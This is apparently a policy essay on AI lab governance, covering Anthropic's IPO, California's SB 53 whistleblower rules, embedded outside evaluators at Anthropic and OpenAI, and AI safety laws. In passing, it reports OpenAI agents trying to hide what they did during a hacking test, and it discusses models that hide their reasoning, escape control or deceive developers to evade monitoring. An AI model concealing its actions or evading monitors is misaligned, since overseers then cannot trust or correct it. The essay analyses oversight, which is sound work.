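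Like the prospectus's other risk factors, these warnings help protect Anthropic from lawsuits, but they don't oblige it to hold anything back. If it always chose the profitable option, shareholders would have no reason to complain that the warnings were too pessimistic.

Anthropic's public benefit status did not seem to deter investors. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested in June that this status could lead some of them to discount the stock. But Anthropic priced its shares above the range it had first announced, and they rose more than 34 percent on the first day, Hindustan Times reported. Buyers may have admired the mission, thought that growth would outweigh its cost, or expected the mission to cost little.

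Research on listed companies gives some reason for concern. In a 2005 paper, John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shivaram Rajgopal surveyed more than 400 financial executives. About 80 percent said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising or maintenance, to meet an earnings target. Much safety research is discretionary in this sense, since a company can postpone it without losing a sale that quarter.

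Shareholders can also change a company's character by getting its leaders replaced. When Etsy, an online marketplace for crafts, went public in 2015, it held a certificate for good social conduct from the nonprofit B Lab. Two years later, after weak results and pressure from an activist investor, its board replaced the chief executive and cut jobs. Etsy then gave up the certificate, which it could have kept only by becoming a benefit corporation.

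Anthropic's shareholders could not sack Amodei, because the founders and the trust have the deciding votes. But they can refuse to buy the next issue of shares. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has $69.8 billion in purchases and leases due within 12 months, which is more than half of its cash and short-term investments. With bills that large, the company still cares about its share price.

The founders' votes also don't protect against pressure from the founders themselves. If Shaya Zarkesh is right that Anthropic weakened its safety policies because its leaders were determined to stay ahead, protecting those leaders from shareholders doesn't address the cause. A patient investor might even have been more willing than they were to wait. Only the trust could resist the founders, and the founders and their employees can remove it.

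If OpenAI went public, new shareholders would get no vote on who runs the company. But the Foundation would see a daily market price for its stake, and most of its directors would also have to answer investors' questions on the company's behalf.

Under Anthropic's plans, the founders' special share will disappear once most of them have gone, and the trust will then have the largest say in the company. According to The Standard, directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third of them up for election each year, so a hostile buyer would need at least two elections to replace most of a board. thezvi expects this handover to come well after the date by which Anthropic anticipates transformative AI. If so, the trustees will have the most power only after the founders have made the decisions the trust was meant to influence.

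## Whistleblower law, outside evaluators and binding rules

Anthropic's founders and staff can remove its trust, and most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors sit on the board of the company they supervise. Many critics have concluded that no company structure will be enough to restrain the profit motive. The employees who signed the 2024 Right to Warn letter wrote that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would not be enough. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quoted that passage in its analysis of SB 1047, an AI safety bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, then signed a milder one, SB 53, in September 2025.

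SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects some employees who report dangers and makes large developers publish safety rules and follow them. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their offices, which no law requires.

### Whom SB 53 protects

According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the law applies to any "frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. A frontier developer with revenue above $500 million in the previous year has extra duties.

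A "covered employee" is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. She may report a specific and substantial danger to the public even if her employer has broken no law. The danger must come from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

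These limits narrowly exclude a danger to 50 people. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the think tank Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), points out that they also exclude a model that could kill hundreds in separate accidents. It compares California with New York, whose general whistleblower law covers a significant danger to even one person.

Other employees have a narrower right under an older California law, which protects anyone who reports a legal violation to the government or to a manager. SB 53 expanded what they can report by creating new legal duties. An accountant who learns that her company skipped a test required by its published safety rules can tell the state, even though safety isn't her job.

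Contractors and outside evaluators get neither protection. LawAI notes that labs often hire contractors to attack models in search of weaknesses, so some of the people most likely to find a danger have the least protection when they report it.

### Warning an outside nonprofit

Suppose a safety researcher at a large California lab learns that her colleagues plan to build a model that will do most of its reasoning without writing it down. She thinks nobody will be able to tell whether the model is plotting to escape. She describes the design to an AI safety nonprofit, and the lab fires her. OpenAI suspected the three researchers it dismissed of doing something similar, which they deny.

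| Element | What SB 53 requires | The researcher's position |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | A frontier developer | Met, if the lab has passed the computing threshold |
| Employee | Responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Probably met; a contractor would fail here |
| Subject | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | Doubtful, because the model does not exist yet |
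| Belief | Reasonable cause to believe the information shows this | Arguable, and stronger if she has test results |
| Recipient | California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem | Not met |
| Retaliation | Punishment for a protected report | Not met, because she made no protected report |

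SB 53 would not protect a whistleblower who told a nonprofit, because it covers only reports to authorities and to certain people inside the company. The older law would not protect her either, since it covers only reports to public bodies and people at work. LawAI adds that SB 53 does not explicitly protect public warnings, even when the danger is imminent.

If she had gone to the attorney general, she would still have had to show that the design was dangerous enough. She could have argued that a model with hidden reasoning might escape control, but the lab would have replied that the model had endangered nobody because it hadn't been built. Her case would have been easier if the lab had promised in its published safety rules to monitor its models' reasoning and then used the new model without doing so, because that would have been a violation.

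Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report inside the company. They must update the employee every month and show the reports to directors every quarter, except to a director whom a report accuses. This could get a warning past a manager who would prefer to ignore it. But LawAI warns that companies may be able to work out who sent a report, especially if only a small safety team can use the channel.

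An employee who is punished after making a protected report has to show only that the report probably contributed to her punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate and independent reasons. A court can issue an order protecting her during the case, and she can recover her legal costs if she wins. However, if she tells both the attorney general and a nonprofit, the company can argue that it would have fired her anyway for giving away its secrets.

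Tech Policy Press criticised SB 53 for lacking a proper set of remedies of its own. This criticism is partly unfair, because the law adds to remedies that California employees already had. But LawAI reports that the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, so the employee's own lawsuit is a much greater threat to a lab.

There is a reasonable case for excluding nonprofits. The attorney general can keep a report confidential, and SB 53 exempts these reports from public records requests, whereas a nonprofit might publish the design or have it stolen. But perhaps only the nonprofit would understand the design. LawAI says that state agencies need more specialist expertise, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in when a danger breaks no law. SB 53 therefore bars a lab from punishing her for telling the state without requiring anyone to act on her report.

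### European and federal protection

Europe's whistleblower directive covers more people, including contractors, shareholders, job applicants, and relatives who might face retaliation at work. Since August 2026 it has expressly covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. It also protects public disclosure in some circumstances, such as when an authority fails to act in time or the public interest is in imminent danger.

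A researcher in Dublin could therefore go to the press in circumstances where her colleague in San Francisco would be taking a serious risk. But she would need to report a breach of EU law, not just a danger. A private conversation with a nonprofit might not be protected, because the directive defines public disclosure as putting information in the public domain.

US Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover contractors and protect reports of substantial and specific dangers, with no minimum of 50 victims. An employee could report such a danger to a federal agency, a member of Congress or a manager, but the bill does not list nonprofits as recipients. Congress does not appear to have passed it by early December 2026. If it isn't law when the current Congress ends in January, its sponsors will have to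 reintroduce it.

### What evaluators may see and publish

An embedded evaluator doesn't have to wait for an employee to take a risk, because the company lets the evaluator see its systems. This differs greatly from ordinary outside testing, in which a company gives testers a model and perhaps some documents. According to METR (2026), when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

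Amodei promised on 12 September to go further, and Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match him. The table compares three of the arrangements.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | METR at Anthropic, announced in October | Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | One from each organisation, for three weeks | Six | Six, for four months |
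| Access | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; staff whom OpenAI approves |
| Publication | A broad summary; only OpenAI got the full 61-page report | Findings on risks, incidents and practices, with no company veto | Two reports; limits on using what employees say |
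| Redactions | OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that | Anthropic can require narrow redactions; METR can question them publicly | OpenAI can request them to protect secrets, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

The rule about disclosing redactions matters because readers know to trust a report less if METR can say that a company removed something important. In the summer pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood could not independently say whether this had happened, unlike in some earlier evaluations, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They said they expected more transparency next time. Only months before, METR had secured better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies including OpenAI. In that report, it could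 state that it knew of no important redactions beyond those it had noted.

Anthropic has given METR the strongest terms so far. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, is in the lowest and needs permission to publish, so not all of Anthropic's evaluators have METR's freedom.

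Even METR can't see a model's architecture, which is its basic design. Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic told staff such details had a high risk of leaking. The architecture affects how much of a model's reasoning people can read. METR's staff might notice that a new model writes down less of its reasoning, but they would have to work out why without seeing the design. The exclusion covers the kind of danger that the invented researcher wanted to report.

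OpenAI announced its embedded assessment programme on 16 November. It chose METR, Transluce and Goodfire as well as Apollo, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training. Transluce will spend six weeks studying the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

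These projects are useful, but they don't give evaluators the "employee level" access that Altman promised. An NPR report carried by Head Topics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, as saying that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, its staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so the employee can't discuss a concern with Apollo without being revealed to OpenAI.

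Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. The most serious omission may be that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment with broader access in early 2027. Altman had not kept his promise by early December, but he may still do so.

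### Who pays the evaluators, and who can send them home

Kokotajlo and Miles Brundage were among more than 100 people who signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They said evaluators should not do other significant business with the company they assess, or accept payment that depends on the findings. They also asked for the same access as senior staff doing similar work, unfiltered contact with the board, and funding that would continue after an unflattering report. Several signers run evaluation organisations and would benefit from these terms, but that doesn't make the terms unreasonable.

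METR comes closest to meeting the conditions on money. METR says it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Its policy has been not to take payment from labs for evaluations, though labs have given it free use of their models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. But Anthropic has chosen the consulting firm Accenture as another evaluator, and Accenture is hard to call independent under the forum's definition because it has a large business helping its own clients use Claude.

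thezvi relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which suggests some independence. But OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's work, so Goodfire is more like a supplier than an inspector.

No law gives these evaluators a right to continued access. Anthropic and OpenAI chose them and can decline to renew their access, so even a well-funded evaluator has a reason to be tactful. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an investigation can't be truly independent if OpenAI has the final say over much of what investigators examine. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support the article's criticism.

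Outside evaluators can lack time as well as independence. Mother Jones reports that the team investigating the Hugging Face attack spent only six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents. Team member Ryan Greenblatt said the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

Evaluators can embarrass a lab, but they can't force it to delay a model. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluation may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions. A regulator could give the findings more influence by requiring a lab to answer each one before release.

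### Rules that apply to competitors too

A law that binds every lab would weaken the usual excuse for rushing. In the earlier example of two labs that distrust each other, a lab gained 7 points by rushing against a careful rival and 21 by rushing against a rival that also rushed. A penalty for rushing of more than 7 points would therefore make caution the better choice against a careful rival, and a penalty of more than 21 would make it the better choice whatever the rival did.

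SB 53 is a modest step in this direction. It requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risk. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

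Under these duties, a safety report that came weeks after launch, like the one for Deep Research, would now break the law if the model passed the computing threshold. OpenAI also could not avoid the duty by saying that a model like GPT-4.1 wasn't "frontier", because the law defines the word. Outsiders would still need to know how much computing power OpenAI had used to tell whether the law covered a model. LawAI found in January 2026 that OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers.

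But SB 53 lets each lab choose its own danger thresholds and safeguards. A lab can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic explained its reasons when it dropped its promise to pause, so a similar retreat would probably be legal. A lab that wrote weak rules and followed them would also be safer in court than one that wrote strict rules and sometimes broke them.

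Labs could use the same provision to make their promises more binding. If OpenAI wrote employee-level access for METR into its framework, failing to provide that access would be a violation, and California could sue. The company could still withdraw the promise, but it would have to justify doing so publicly.

The table compares the main rules. The last row covers the accord that President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed on 29 September 2026.

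| Rule | Main duties | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
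| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | None | Voluntary |

The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. Anthropic earned $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter. If delaying a model for eight weeks would cost $1.1 billion, a lab would save money by releasing it and paying the fines for a thousand violations. If OpenAI's 2026 revenue is the $35 billion it expects, its maximum European fine would be about $1.05 billion, which an executive would have to take seriously.

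Fines matter less to someone who is racing out of fear of a rival, because no amount of money would make up for losing. The European Commission has stronger powers for that case. It can examine a model itself, appoint independent experts to do so, and require a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Of all the remedies discussed here, this comes closest to letting an outsider inspect a company's work without its permission and stop something dangerous. But these powers apply to the European market, so they would not stop a lab from using a dangerous model internally in California.

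None of this requires labs to hire outside auditors in California. A draft of SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but legislators removed the requirement. Illinois's SB 315 provides for outside audits. An auditor with a legal right to see records could check claims such as those about OpenAI's 20 percent pledge, which outsiders had to take on trust. But the audit would be only as strict as its standard, and a lab that wrote its own standard could pass easily.

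The White House accord includes much of what critics want, such as outside auditors, but no court can enforce it, so a company can later ignore it without legal penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported. It has had some effect, since OpenAI said its new assessments support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

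Congress could override state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. A national law could bind every American lab equally, or replace the state rules with weaker ones.

### Enforcement so far

No government appears to have fined a frontier lab under any of these laws by early December 2026. The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February, weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project, one of the groups behind the OpenAI Files, said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model with advanced hacking skills, without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if such a model could also act on its own for long periods. It admitted that the wording was ambiguous, and a lab that writes its own rules can benefit from such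 ambiguity.

California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack is much more serious, but the state's reported claims are not based on SB 53, possibly because the attack fits that law poorly. Most of the law's definitions of a critical safety incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI's agents tried to hide what they had done in a test of hacking rather than deception, so a lawyer could argue that this definition applies, but it is not a good sign that the law doesn't clearly cover an attack on that scale.

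From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must publish one of employees' reports. Both summaries will be anonymous and combine many cases, so the public may learn how often labs report trouble but not which labs do.

### Objections from the companies and their defenders

The companies worry most about trade secrets. Evaluators could take what they learn to a competitor, The Straits Times reported, and a leaked technique can't be taken back. The risk is real, but companies can limit it without controlling the findings. In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building, and staff accompanied the evaluators. OpenAI's new protocols also include cooling-off periods. SB 53 offers a sensible compromise for published documents. A lab may remove secrets,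 but it must describe and justify what it removed as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years.

Security is a stronger objection, because every organisation with access to a lab gives thieves another target. In 2026, METR disclosed the theft of a key for using public models and a later probe of its systems, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Labs can reduce this risk by keeping sensitive material on their own systems and giving access to a few well-protected evaluators instead of many. But this restricts who can check the results, and can limit competition among evaluators.

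Other opponents fear that large firms will capture the system by supporting rules that small competitors can't afford to follow, or by turning their evaluators into friendly suppliers. SB 53 largely avoids the first problem by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The second is harder to avoid because labs now choose their own evaluators. A public body could assign evaluators and pay them from a levy on all the labs, so that no evaluator would lose its income by annoying one company. Labs could capture that body too, but more of their attempts to influence it would be public than with a private contractor.

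The last objection is that outside control will slow development and help China. Publishing a framework and a summary of tests takes little time, and SB 53 lets a company put the information in the safety report it already writes. A binding audit before release could take weeks, and a power to withdraw a model could set a company back much further. Former employees such as Jacob Coxon would see some of that delay as the purpose of the law. European rules apply to a Chinese lab that sells in Europe, but neither the EU nor California can inspect a model that a lab trains and uses only in China.
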